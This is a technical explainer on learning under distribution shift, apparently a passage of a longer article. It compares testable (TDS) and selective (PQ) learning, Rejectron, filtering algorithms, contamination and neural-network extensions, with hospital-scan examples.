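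Several results in 2026 weakened related assumptions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in time n^O(log n), far below exponential. The attack exploits the extra algebraic properties that make cryptography with structured lattices more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The halfspace proofs use unstructured LWE, where the equations are independent. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured systems, and some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for them.

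*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) is more directly relevant. It gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for some choices of modulus and error size. This is barely subexponential, since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million. Hardness proofs for learning usually assume only that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^c) for a constant c below 1, and Hu's algorithm is slower than that for every such c once n is large. The algorithm also does not cover the standard case, in which both the modulus and the errors grow like powers of n.

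The Cryptography Incident Review Group also mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take fully exponential time. The attack in Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), written largely by ChatGPT, reduces the exponent only by about the square root of a logarithm. The assumption behind the halfspace bound therefore still stood at the start of December 2026.

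For parities, the relevant problem is learning parity with noise, where each label is flipped with a fixed probability. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*, from August 2026, still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the hidden parity. This assumption is weaker than the nearly exponential bound in the table, but it is enough to make agnostic learning of parities harder than certifying them. The new lattice attacks do not directly affect this problem, because they rely on errors being small compared with a large modulus, and a flipped label is the largest possible error modulo 2.

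## Is rejecting single test points harder than rejecting the whole test set?

Suppose hospital B has 2,000 scans to classify, of which 1,800 resemble hospital A's and 200 come from an unfamiliar machine. A TDS learner may reject all 2,000 because the test distribution differs from the training distribution. A learner that can reject single scans could set aside the 200 and label the rest. If the labels are perfect and the training distribution can be anything, rejecting single scans is no harder than rejecting the whole set, up to polynomial factors in the running time, even though it takes 2,000 decisions instead of one.

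### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced the model for this task. They called it PQ learning, after the letters P and Q for the training and test distributions. The learner receives the same data as a TDS learner, but it outputs a classifier h together with a selector g, which accepts an input x if g(x) = 1 and rejects it if g(x) = 0. For every rule f in the class and every pair of distributions, two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

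- Accuracy: Pr_test[ g(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε.
- Rejection rate: Pr_train[ g(x) = 0 ] ≤ ε.

The second condition concerns training inputs because no fixed limit on test rejections is possible. If A treats only children and B only adults, the learner may have to reject every patient at B. But the limit carries over to B as far as the two distributions overlap. We can draw a test input by drawing a training input and replacing it with a probability equal to the total variation distance, so

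Pr_test[ g(x) = 0 ] ≤ Pr_train[ g(x) = 0 ] + TV(D, D′).

In the example, the distance is at most 0.1, so with ε = 1% the learner rejects at most about 11% of B's scans and at most about 1% of the ordinary ones.

Hospital B can count its rejections without labels, but not its errors. The accuracy condition measures errors as a share of all test points, not of the accepted ones. If the selector rejects 95% of B's scans and ε is 2%, up to 40% of the remaining predictions could be wrong.

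Rejections can also fall mostly on patients who are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this can be harmful in itself and say that collecting more diverse training data is sometimes better.

### Rejectron

In the earlier threshold example, 1,200 of the 2,000 test points fell in the gap between 0.48 and 0.50, and a TDS learner had to reject the whole set. A PQ learner can reject just the gap, which contains only 2% of the training distribution, and label the other 800 points. In high dimensions, however, rejecting the whole disagreement region can mean rejecting too many inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, about 68% of Gaussian inputs fall where a learned homogeneous halfspace disagrees with at least one other homogeneous halfspace within 0.01 radians of it.

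Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, uses the test inputs to decide which disagreements matter. With perfect labels, it works as follows.

1. Find a rule h in the class that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test sample, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

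The true rule f is always one of the candidates in step 2, so the algorithm stops only when h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the accepted test sample. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region contains no input from the training sample, and only a few rules define it, so it is unlikely to contain many fresh training inputs either.

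For halfspaces in 20 dimensions, a million labelled and a million unlabelled inputs are enough to guarantee a rejection rate of at most 5% and a test error of at most 10%. Both limits shrink like √(d/n), where n is the size of each sample and d here is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. Halving them takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much for halving an ordinary learner's error.

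Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require this slower rate. To see how it can arise, suppose 1,000 rare conditions each affect one in 100,000 of A's patients, and ten of the conditions require treatment. B sees only these conditions, all equally often. A sample of 100,000 patients from A misses about 370 of them. For each missed condition, the learner has two options:

- It can reject the condition, which adds 1/100,000 to the rejection rate.
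- It can predict "no treatment". This is wrong about 1% of the time and affects 1/1,000 of B's patients, so it adds about 1/100,000 to the expected error.

The total is nearly 0.4% whatever the learner does. At hospital A, predicting "no treatment" for every rare condition would give an error of only 0.01%.

### Why the selector needs to see the test set

An adversary can exploit a selector designed without test data by finding one input that the classifier gets wrong and the selector accepts, then repeating it in the test set. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the repetition is suspicious only when the test points are examined together.

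Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. Half of their test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was thousands of nearly identical copies of a few images that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone what to reject, had an error rate of 77% on this set, compared with 0.02% on ordinary letters. A simple method related to Rejectron instead trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected images that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable cut-off, it had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron's approach to deep networks.

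Rejectron also has a guarantee that holds for the test sample itself, even if an adversary who knows h chooses every test input individually. The definition of TDS learning, by contrast, assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

### The oracle and the cost of noise

In step 2, Rejectron searches the whole class by fitting a rule to an artificial data set. This data set contains the training inputs with h's labels and the unrejected test inputs with the opposite of h's labels. Each training input counts n + 1 times, so that all the test inputs together cannot outweigh it. c is the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on this data set.

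The artificial labels need not fit any rule in the class, so finding c means learning from noisy labels. For halfspaces this is NP-hard in general. Rejectron is therefore efficient only if it has an oracle, a subroutine that solves the fitting problem and whose running time is not counted.

Real label noise creates a limit that no oracle can remove. Suppose some rule in the class is wrong on at most a fraction η of cases at each hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%. Rejectron comes close to this limit.

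For example, suppose ten diagnoses each account for 1% of A's patients and 10% of B's. At A, the correct label for all ten is −1. At B it is +1 for one of them, but the data do not show which. A rule that outputs +1 only for that diagnosis has an error of 1% at A and 0% at B, so the joint error λ is 1%. If the learner outputs −1 for all ten, it is wrong on 10% of B's patients. To be sure of avoiding this error, it must reject all ten diagnoses, which make up 10% of A's patients.

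In general, a PQ learner with rejection rate η can't guarantee an error much below λ/η. A TDS learner avoids this trade-off in the example because B's patients clearly differ from A's, so it can reject them all. With noisy labels, rejecting single points is therefore harder than rejecting the whole test set, even with unlimited data and computing time.

### Reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade replaced Rejectron's oracle with a weaker one and proved that no weaker one would do. Their oracle is a reliable learner, which handles noise on one side only. Given examples with arbitrary labels, a positive reliable learner must output a classifier with two properties:

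- It wrongly outputs +1 on at most a fraction ε of examples.
- It misses at most a fraction ε more of the positive examples than the best rule in the class that has no false positives at all.

A reliable learner must be able to do this for both labels, so that it can also avoid false negatives.

Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first fits a classifier c to the training data, then handles the inputs that c labels −1 and +1 separately. For the −1 part, it builds a data set in which half the examples are training inputs with their true labels and half are test inputs, all labelled +1. A positive reliable learner then finds a rule that labels many of the test inputs +1 but almost none of the training inputs whose true label is −1. The algorithm rejects the inputs that this rule labels +1, and repeats the process until the rule it finds labels very few test inputs +1.

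This works because the true rule f has no false positives on the artificial data. The training labels come from f, and every test input has the label +1. The reliable learner must therefore label almost as many test inputs +1 as f would. When it labels very few +1, f must be +1 on very few of the remaining test inputs, so labelling them all −1 is safe. The algorithm treats the +1 part the same way, with the labels reversed.

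Conversely, we can turn a PQ learner into a positive reliable learner. We give the PQ learner the negative examples as labelled training data and the inputs of the positive examples as unlabelled test data. We then output −1 wherever it predicts −1, and +1 wherever it predicts +1 or rejects. The resulting classifier has few false positives, because the PQ learner rejects few inputs from its training distribution. We can also keep the PQ learner's error on that distribution low by mixing some training inputs into its test data. The classifier has few extra false negatives, because the PQ learner's predictions on the positive examples nearly match those of the best rule without false positives.

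Reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning and probably easier. The certificate for parities described earlier is also a PQ learner if it rejects only the inputs whose labels remain unknown, while agnostic learning of parities seems intractable.

### Conjunctions and the DNF barrier

PQ learning is probably harder than ordinary learning, even for simple rules. Conjunctions, such as "diabetic and over 60", are easy to learn from perfect labels. But Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, and whether such a learner exists has been an open problem since 1984.

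A DNF formula is an "or" of conjunctions, such as "(diabetic and over 60) or (pregnant and anaemic)". None of its conjunctions is true for a negative example, and if there are s of them, some conjunction is true for at least 1/s of the positive examples. A reliable learner for conjunctions therefore finds a rule that has almost no false positives and identifies nearly that fraction of the positives. This rule is slightly better than guessing, and boosting, a standard technique, can combine many such rules into an accurate classifier.

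No efficient DNF learner appears to be known as of December 2026, so the barrier still seems to stand. The evidence that none exists rests on several unproved assumptions, listed in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025). One is that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify that typical random lists of logical constraints have no solution. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) still relied on a version of this assumption in September 2026. Another is that certain very simple pseudorandom generators exist. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that if they do, then for some DNF formulas, no polynomial-time learner can get its error even slightly below 50%.

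OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects a related lower bound, described in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), that depends on a randomized version of the hypothesis. But that bound applies only to learners that output a DNF formula. The assumptions behind the general barrier rule out polynomial-time algorithms, so a subexponential algorithm does not contradict them.

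### From single points to the whole set

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner and measures the fraction of a fresh test sample that its selector rejects. If the fraction is above 2ε, the TDS learner rejects the whole test set. Otherwise, it accepts and uses the classifier h on every point.

The classifier errs on an accepted point with probability at most ε, and a point is rejected with probability at most slightly above 2ε, so the total error is at most a little over 3ε. If there is no shift, the selector rejects at most a fraction ε of the test distribution, so it is very unlikely to reject more than a fraction 2ε of the test set. TDS learning is therefore no harder than PQ learning.

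### From the whole set to single points

The converse is much less obvious, because a TDS learner that rejects a test set doesn't indicate which points caused the rejection. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues showed how to get this information by running the learner many times.

If the TDS learner reliably accepts test samples, a selector that accepts every point is enough. Suppose instead that it rejects samples of m test points at least 2% of the time. By completeness, it rejects samples of m training inputs at most 1% of the time. If we replace the m training inputs with test inputs one by one, the learner's chance of accepting falls by at least one percentage point in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 1/m of a percentage point.

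This gives a test for single points. The test keeps the other m − 1 points fixed, puts a new point x in the critical position, and runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, the test guesses that x is a training point, and otherwise that it is a test point. This is a weak distinguisher. With m = 1,000, the probability that it guesses "training" differs between training and test points by only about 0.001 percentage points.

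Boosting is the usual way to strengthen such a weak guess. AdaBoost, the best-known method, gives more weight to the points that earlier guesses got wrong, then finds a new guess on the reweighted data. But the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data, in which case it provides no new distinguisher and the boosting can't continue. The classifier it provides instead is accurate on the reweighted test distribution but may do badly on the original.

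Klivans and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the input space into regions instead of reweighting it. If the TDS learner accepts within a region, its classifier is accurate for the test points there, so the algorithm can keep that classifier for the region and continue with the others.

The division uses a branching program, a network of nodes arranged in levels. At each node, a weak distinguisher sends a point in one of two directions, depending on whether it looks more like a training or a test point. Points at the same level that have been classified as "training" the same number of times share a node, so level t has only t nodes, whereas a tree would have 2^(t−1). This leaves enough data at most nodes to build the next distinguisher. The method extends martingale boosting, which Long and Servedio developed in 2005.

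Each point ends up in one of three kinds of region:

- In a certified region, the TDS learner accepts. The selector accepts these points, and h uses the region's own classifier.
- A mostly-test region contains far more of the test distribution than of the training distribution. The selector rejects these points, which costs few training inputs.
- A mostly-training region contains very little of the test distribution. The selector accepts these points and h labels them +1, since even wrong labels there add little to the test error.

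Both the error and the rejection rate are at most a constant multiple of ε. In the example with the scans, the unfamiliar machine's images would fall in mostly-test regions. Once they are removed, the remaining test scans have the same distribution as A's, so the TDS learner has to accept them.

The proof needs only the weak completeness condition, which requires the learner to accept when the training and test distributions are equal. Even a TDS learner that rejects at the slightest sign of a shift is therefore useful, because each rejection helps to locate the shift.

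The reduction takes polynomial time but is far too slow to use. The number of levels grows like m²·log(1/ε), which is nearly 5 million for m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants. Classifying one patient can mean running the TDS learner at every level. The routing is also partly random, so the selector may accept a patient on one run and reject them on the next.

A version for noisy labels turns a TDS learner with error O(λ) into a PQ learner with rejection rate about η and error about λ/η, for any η the user chooses. Up to constants, this is the best possible trade-off when labels are noisy.

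### What the equivalence implies for halfspaces

With perfect labels and arbitrary training distributions, TDS learning, PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors, so any evidence that one is hard applies to all three.

For halfspaces, the argument resembles the one for DNF formulas. The points outside an intersection of k halfspaces form a union of the k opposite halfspaces. None of these contains a point of the intersection, and at least one contains at least 1/k of the points outside. A reliable learner with error somewhat below 1/k can therefore find a rule that catches many of the outside points, and boosting can combine such rules into an accurate classifier for the intersection. Certifying a halfspace with 1% error is thus at least about as hard as learning an intersection of 100 halfspaces, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for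 learning an intersection of even two.

Assuming a margin does not make the problem easier. A point's margin is its distance from the hyperplane divided by its length, and ordinary learning is especially easy when every point has a large margin. But every conjunction is a halfspace with a reasonable margin. If a conjunction requires k entries to be 1, their sum is k for a positive record and at most k − 1 for a negative one, so a hyperplane halfway between these values is some distance from every record. Restricting the data to a region preserves the margin, so the reduction still works, and a TDS learner for halfspaces with a margin would give an efficient DNF learner.

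However, a Gaussian distribution does not stay Gaussian when restricted, so a TDS learner designed for Gaussian training inputs has no guarantee on the inputs that reach a particular node. The equivalence therefore does not cover a fixed training distribution, for which efficient learners of both kinds exist for some classes. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether the two models are also equivalent in that setting. They suggest constant-depth circuits with uniform inputs as a possible difference, because they knew of an efficient TDS learner for these circuits but no efficient PQ learner. *Iterative Chow Filtering* has extended the polynomial method behind that TDS learner to PQ learning, and no one has proved that the models differ.

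### Asking for labels before seeing the test set

Klivans and colleagues also avoided the hardness for halfspaces by letting the learner make membership queries. With these queries, PQ learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time for every training distribution. The learner must stop querying before it sees the test set, because otherwise it could ask for the labels of the test points.

A homogeneous halfspace depends only on an input's direction, so the algorithm can scale every input to length 1. It then repeats three steps.

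1. Apply a Forster transform, a linear map followed by rescaling to length 1, that spreads the remaining training inputs evenly over all directions. If too many of them lie in a lower-dimensional subspace for this to work, do it within that subspace.
2. Draw random Gaussian points, ask for their labels, and average label times point. The result ŵ is close to the true normal vector w in the transformed space.
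3. Accept the inputs that lie far enough from the hyperplane of ŵ, label them by their side of it, and set them aside.

If w has length 1 and ŵ is within γ/3 of it, then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for every input x of length 1. An input with |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3 is therefore on the same side of both hyperplanes, so ŵ labels it correctly. The Forster transform ensures that at least about one in 4d of the remaining training inputs is far enough from the hyperplane to be accepted. In 100 dimensions, about 2,100 rounds reduce the unlabelled share of the training sample below 0.5%. The learner puts a new patient through the same rounds, uses the first label produced, and rejects the patient if no round produces one. The same method handles general halfspaces if each input is given one extra coordinate that is always 1.

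This learner never uses the test inputs. With high probability, every label it gives is correct, whatever the test distribution. Earlier work proved that such a strong guarantee takes exponentially many queries, but that result applies only when all queries lie within a fixed distance of the origin, and this learner can query any point.

That freedom is hard to provide in a hospital. In 100 dimensions, the algorithm as written requires more than a billion labels per round, for random combinations of measurements that may not describe any possible patient.

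The result contrasts with Lange and Qiao's finding that queries barely help testable learning. Their proof uses random labels as the answers to queries, which is possible when labels can be arbitrarily noisy but not here, where one halfspace determines every answer.

### Deciding when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions by copying an expert. Each decision affects what the system faces next. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where an expert drove but not how the driver steered. The learner outputs a policy and a rule for when to stop. The system must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must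 do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the number of recorded trips needed grows with the square of trip length. A trip of 100 steps would require about 10,000 times as many recordings as a single decision. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, evaluates whole trips instead. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

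A small set of validators is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose the expert's policy and K validators are drawn independently from the same distribution over policies. Then the probability that the expert departs from the learner's policy before every validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, the learner would miss the expert's first departure on at most 1% of trips. The expert's policy is not actually drawn at random, but the minimax theorem from game theory gives a way to choose validators at random that works equally well against every policy that fits the demonstrations. If policies are deterministic and the total cost of a trip has a fixed limit, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the trip.

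## How can a learner find and discard suspicious test points efficiently?

Rejectron is slow because it has to search the class for a rule that fits the training labels but disagrees with the learned classifier on many test inputs. If the training distribution is well behaved, a learner can instead search for a low-degree polynomial that is small on the training inputs but large on many test inputs. This search takes polynomial time for any fixed degree.

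Sandwiching polynomials bound a rule from above and below at every input. So if no low-degree polynomial is much larger on the accepted test points than in training, the classifier can't disagree with any rule in the class much more often on those points than in training.

### Hypercontractivity

"Well behaved" here means hypercontractive. A distribution is hypercontractive if, for some constant A, every polynomial p of degree ℓ and every t ≥ 2 satisfy

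E[|p(x)|^t] ≤ (At)^(tℓ) · E[|p(x)|]^t.

Under a hypercontractive distribution, a low-degree polynomial cannot be tiny on almost all inputs and enormous on the rest. For a Gaussian coordinate, the average square is 1.57 times the square of the average absolute value. For a measurement that is 1,000 for one patient in a million and 0 for everyone else, that ratio is a million, which breaks the condition. Gaussians, all log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on the hypercube are hypercontractive.

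Under the condition, a moderate training sample gives reliable averages for all low-degree polynomials at once. The condition also ensures that few training inputs give a huge value to a polynomial of ordinary average size, so a selector can reject inputs that do without rejecting many training inputs.

### Filtering by average squares

Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave the first efficient filter of this kind in their 2024 paper *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. Their method, spectral outlier removal, needs only unlabelled inputs from both hospitals, a degree k and a number α between 0 and 1 that controls how cautiously it discards points.

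1. Consider all polynomials of degree at most k whose average square in training is 1. Discard every test point at which one of them is enormous.
2. Find the polynomial p among them with the largest average square on the remaining test points, counting discarded points as zero. If this average is at most about 50/α, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cut-off τ such that points with p(x)² > τ are at least 10/α times as common in the test sample as in the training sample. Discard those test points and return to step 2.

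The selector applies the same cut-offs to new patients. Step 2 is an eigenvalue calculation. The cut-off in step 3 always exists because the average of p² is the area under the curve showing the share of points with p² above each τ. If the test curve were below 10/α times the training curve at every τ, the test average would be too small to trigger the step.

For example, suppose the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. At hospital B, 90% of inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the other 10% are all at the point 5. With α = 1 and p(x) = x², the average of p² is 0.2 on the training inputs and about 62.7 on the test inputs, more than 300 times as large. Inputs with |x| > 0.99 make up about 11% of the test sample but only 1% of the training inputs, so the filter can discard them. This removes all the points at 5 (if step 1 has not already done so) and very little else.

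The filter guarantees two things, with high probability:

- For every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p² on the test distribution, counting rejected points as zero, is at most 200/α times its training average.
- The selector rejects at most a fraction α · TV(D, D′) + ε/2 of the training distribution.

The second guarantee holds because every discarded region contains far more of the test distribution than of the training distribution. Earlier filters of this type were designed for corrupted training data in which outliers are a minority. This one works even if almost every test point is an outlier and an adversary picks the outliers one by one.

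### From the filter to a PQ learner

The moment-matching proof required the test moments to equal the training moments, so that squared distances that were small in training would stay small on the test data. With the filter, these distances may grow by a factor of about 400/η, where η is the rejection rate the user allows. They still end up small if the sandwiching polynomials are accurate enough, with an average squared gap in training of about εη instead of ε.

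For classes with such L2 sandwiching polynomials, Goel and colleagues obtain a PQ learner with a rejection rate of at most η and an error of O(λ/η) + ε. The extra accuracy requires polynomials of higher degree. For halfspaces with noisy labels, Gaussian training inputs and η = ε, the running time is d^Õ(1/ε⁴), compared with d^Õ(1/ε²) for certifying a whole test set.

With perfect labels, PQ learning of general halfspaces takes time d^O(log 1/ε), the same as TDS learning. If both labels are common in the training data, the selector rejects every point in the disagreement region and can be built without test data. Otherwise, the filter replaces the moment test. It keeps the high moments of the remaining test points within a factor of about 400/ε of their Gaussian values, and using moments of a somewhat higher degree compensates for that factor.

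L2 sandwiching is a serious restriction for DNF formulas because the best known L2 sandwiching degree for a formula of size s grows like √s, while the L1 degree grows like log² s. In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues listed as open whether L1 sandwiching is enough for PQ learning. Two months later, *Iterative Chow Filtering* proved that L1 sandwiching is enough.

### Why the accepted points cannot match exactly

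The Chow-matching tester for whole test sets already worked with L1 sandwiching. *Iterative Chow Filtering* gives a simple example in which no selector can discard test points so that the classifier's Chow parameters on the remaining ones match those in training, which rules out the obvious way to extend the tester.

Let the training inputs be uniform on [−1, 1] and the test inputs uniform on [0, 1], and let the classifier f̂ output 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A selector that rejects few training inputs must accept almost all of [0, 1]. The average of f̂ is then close to 1 on the accepted test inputs but 1/2 on the training inputs. A TDS learner could reject the whole test set here, but a PQ learner cannot.

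The new filter therefore enforces only an upper limit. It handles the inputs that f̂ labels 1 separately from those it labels 0. For each group and every nonnegative low-degree polynomial p, the average of p over the group's accepted test points may be at most about R times its average over the group's training points, with all other inputs counted as zero in both averages. While some p violates this limit, the algorithm finds a cut-off value of p above which the group's points are at least R times as common in the test sample as in training, and discards those test points.

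In the example with 10% of test inputs at the point 5, let f̂ again output 1 for x ≥ 0, and take p(x) = x. The average of f̂(x)·x is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 on the test inputs and 0.25 in training. The ratio is 3.8, which is too high for R = 2. After we discard the points at 5, the test average is 0.45 and the ratio is 1.8, which passes. Every other nonnegative polynomial passes too, because the accepted test inputs are 1.8 times as dense on [0, 1] as the training inputs.

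The published algorithm takes the smallest qualifying cut-off. For R = 2, this is barely above zero, so the selector would reject nearly every test input and almost half of the training distribution. The theorem permits this, since it only limits the rejection rate to about 1/R. But its proof works for any qualifying cut-off, including 1, which would remove only the points at 5.

For a rejection rate of at most 5%, R has to be 20. The polynomial x has a ratio of 3.8, which is now too low to detect the points at 5, but x⁴ has a ratio of about 627. The smallest qualifying cut-off is about 0.99, which discards only about half a percent of the training inputs.

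### Why L1 sandwiching is now enough

Let f\* be the rule with outputs 0 and 1 that attains the joint error λ, and let p_down and p_up be its sandwiching polynomials.

1. The classifier can disagree with f\* by outputting 1 where f\* is 0. The share of test points that are accepted and have this kind of disagreement is the average of f̂·(1 − f\*) over the accepted points.
2. Since p_down is never above f\*, this average is at most that of f̂·(1 − p_down). The polynomial 1 − p_down is never negative, so the filter keeps its average below R times the training average, up to a small error.
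3. In training, replacing p_down with f\* again changes the average by at most the average gap between p_up and p_down.
4. The same argument with p_up covers the points where f̂ is 0 and f\* is 1.

So f̂ and f\* disagree on the accepted test points at most about R times as often as in training. The gap enters the bound unsquared because the classifier appears in the averages. The spectral filter does not use the classifier, so its proof relies on the squared distance between the fitted polynomial and f\*. The learner does not need p_up or p_down, since the filter's guarantee holds for any fixed pair of low-degree polynomials.

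With R = 1/η, the selector rejects at most a fraction η of the training distribution, and the error on accepted test points is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of f\*, and opt is the lowest training error in the class. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of cases at each hospital. A rejection rate of 10% then gives an error bound of 2.1% plus ε, a rate of 5% gives 4.1%, and a rate of 1% gives 20.1%. The spectral filter's bound has the same form, but following the constants through its proof gives a multiple of λ/η above 10,000, which makes it useless in this example.

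### Running times before and after

The table shows running times for PQ learning with perfect labels and a constant error and rejection rate.

| Concept class | Training marginal | Before May 2026 | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform on the hypercube | d^(√s · (log s)^O(t)), formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) |
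| Signs of degree-2 polynomials | uniform on the hypercube | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| Signs of constant-degree polynomials | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | polynomial in d |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | isotropic log-concave | none | polynomial in d |

For DNF formulas, the new running time is close to that of the classic PAC learner of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which assumes no distribution shift.

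The result in the last row became possible because the new filter doesn't need a bound on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. Hypercontractivity already bounds the polynomials' average squares.

These gains are theoretical. For a DNF formula of size one million, the exponent falls from about 1,000 to about 400, ignoring constants. Learning a separate label for each of the 2^d possible inputs is still faster unless d is above about 5,000. For signs of degree-2 polynomials, the exponent is constant but around 10^18 when ε and η are both 0.1. With 20 coordinates, degree-4 polynomials and the same ε and η, the proof also requires an unrealistic number of test inputs, around 10^80. It is also unknown whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials.

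### Accepting small shifts

No two hospitals have exactly the same distribution of patients, but a moment-matching learner can reject a whole test set because of one extreme input in a million. A tolerant TDS learner must accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test marginals is at most a chosen θ.

A filter makes this possible because it can discard the extreme input and keep the rest. The learner then checks what share of a fresh test sample the selector rejects and uses it to decide whether to accept the test set. This is the same test as in the earlier conversion of a PQ learner into a TDS learner, except that the limit allows for a shift of size θ. The rejected share adds to the error bound. Nobody has to verify that the true distance is below θ, because soundness holds for any test distribution.

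With the spectral filter and α = 1, Goel and colleagues get an error of O(λ) + 2θ + ε. Their learner also accepts some large shifts, provided that no set of inputs is more than twice as likely at B as at A. For example, if A's inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and B's on [0, 1], the total variation distance is 0.5, but the filter should discard nothing, because it searches for regions at least ten times as common at B. Goel and colleagues leave open whether filtering can produce universal learners, which must accept a whole family of distributions.

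The Chow filter gives a tolerant learner with an error of at most

λ_test + R(λ_train + opt) + θ·R/(R − 1) + ε

for any R above 1. Choosing R close to 1 turns this into λ + opt + 4√θ + ε, which is the sharpest form in λ but is costly in θ. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases at each hospital and θ is 1%, that version allows an error of 43% plus ε, while R = 2 allows only 7% plus ε.

The theorem still doesn't guarantee acceptance for harmless shifts that are large in total variation, such as rounding to four decimal places. The learner might well accept rounded data anyway, since rounding barely changes the averages of low-degree polynomials.

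### Filtering contaminated training data

The same idea works when the suspicious points are in the training set. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of contamination, and in both the classifier has to do well on the clean distribution.

Under bounded contamination, an adversary replaces up to a fraction η of the labelled examples with arbitrary ones. Without a filter, a single bad example can make polynomial regression fail, because any non-constant polynomial takes enormous values somewhere far from the origin. Filtering limits the damage that the remaining bad examples can do. Klivans and colleagues achieve an error of 2η + ε, and no learner can do better than 2η in general. Their method needs only polynomials that approximate the rule on average, not sandwiching polynomials.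 For a fixed accuracy, it therefore takes about as long as the best known methods for noisy labels alone, including 2^Õ(√d) for monotone functions.

Under heavy contamination, the adversary can't remove clean examples but can add so many others that only one in Q is clean. Suppose a data set has 1,000 clean records and 9,000 added ones, so Q = 10, and the best rule in the class mislabels 200 of the 10,000. The learner can't tell which records are clean, so its guarantee allows for all 200 mistakes being on clean ones, which gives an error of at most 200/1,000 = 20%, plus ε. No learner can guarantee less than half of this bound. The guarantee is useful only when one rule fits nearly all the added records too. If their labels were random, the best rule would mislabel thousands of them and the bound would exceed 100%.

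Here the learner does need L1 sandwiching polynomials. For intersections of k halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, an excess error of 0.1 and half the data clean, this requirement raises the running time from d^O(log k) under bounded contamination to d^O(k⁶). The 2026 sandwiching polynomials reduce it to about d^(k³). Monotone functions require exponentially many samples, as in TDS learning.

The filter also gives tolerant tester-learners when there is no distribution shift. For functions of halfspaces, these are the first with error close to opt under any fixed log-concave distribution. Finding such a tester-learner had been an open problem even for a single halfspace and even without requiring tolerance.

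## Does anything comparable exist for neural networks?

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS learners for small neural networks. These algorithms output a polynomial whose error is guaranteed relative to that of the best network of a given kind. For large networks that are already trained, other researchers have proved error bounds that hold for every shift up to a stated size, but the user has to know that the actual shift is within that size.

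### Predicting numbers instead of labels

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, the activation. Two common activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. The network outputs a number, such as a prediction of how many days a patient will stay in hospital.

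For such predictions, the natural measure of error is the typical size of a mistake. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the root mean square:

loss(h; test) = √( average over the test distribution of (y − h(x))² ).

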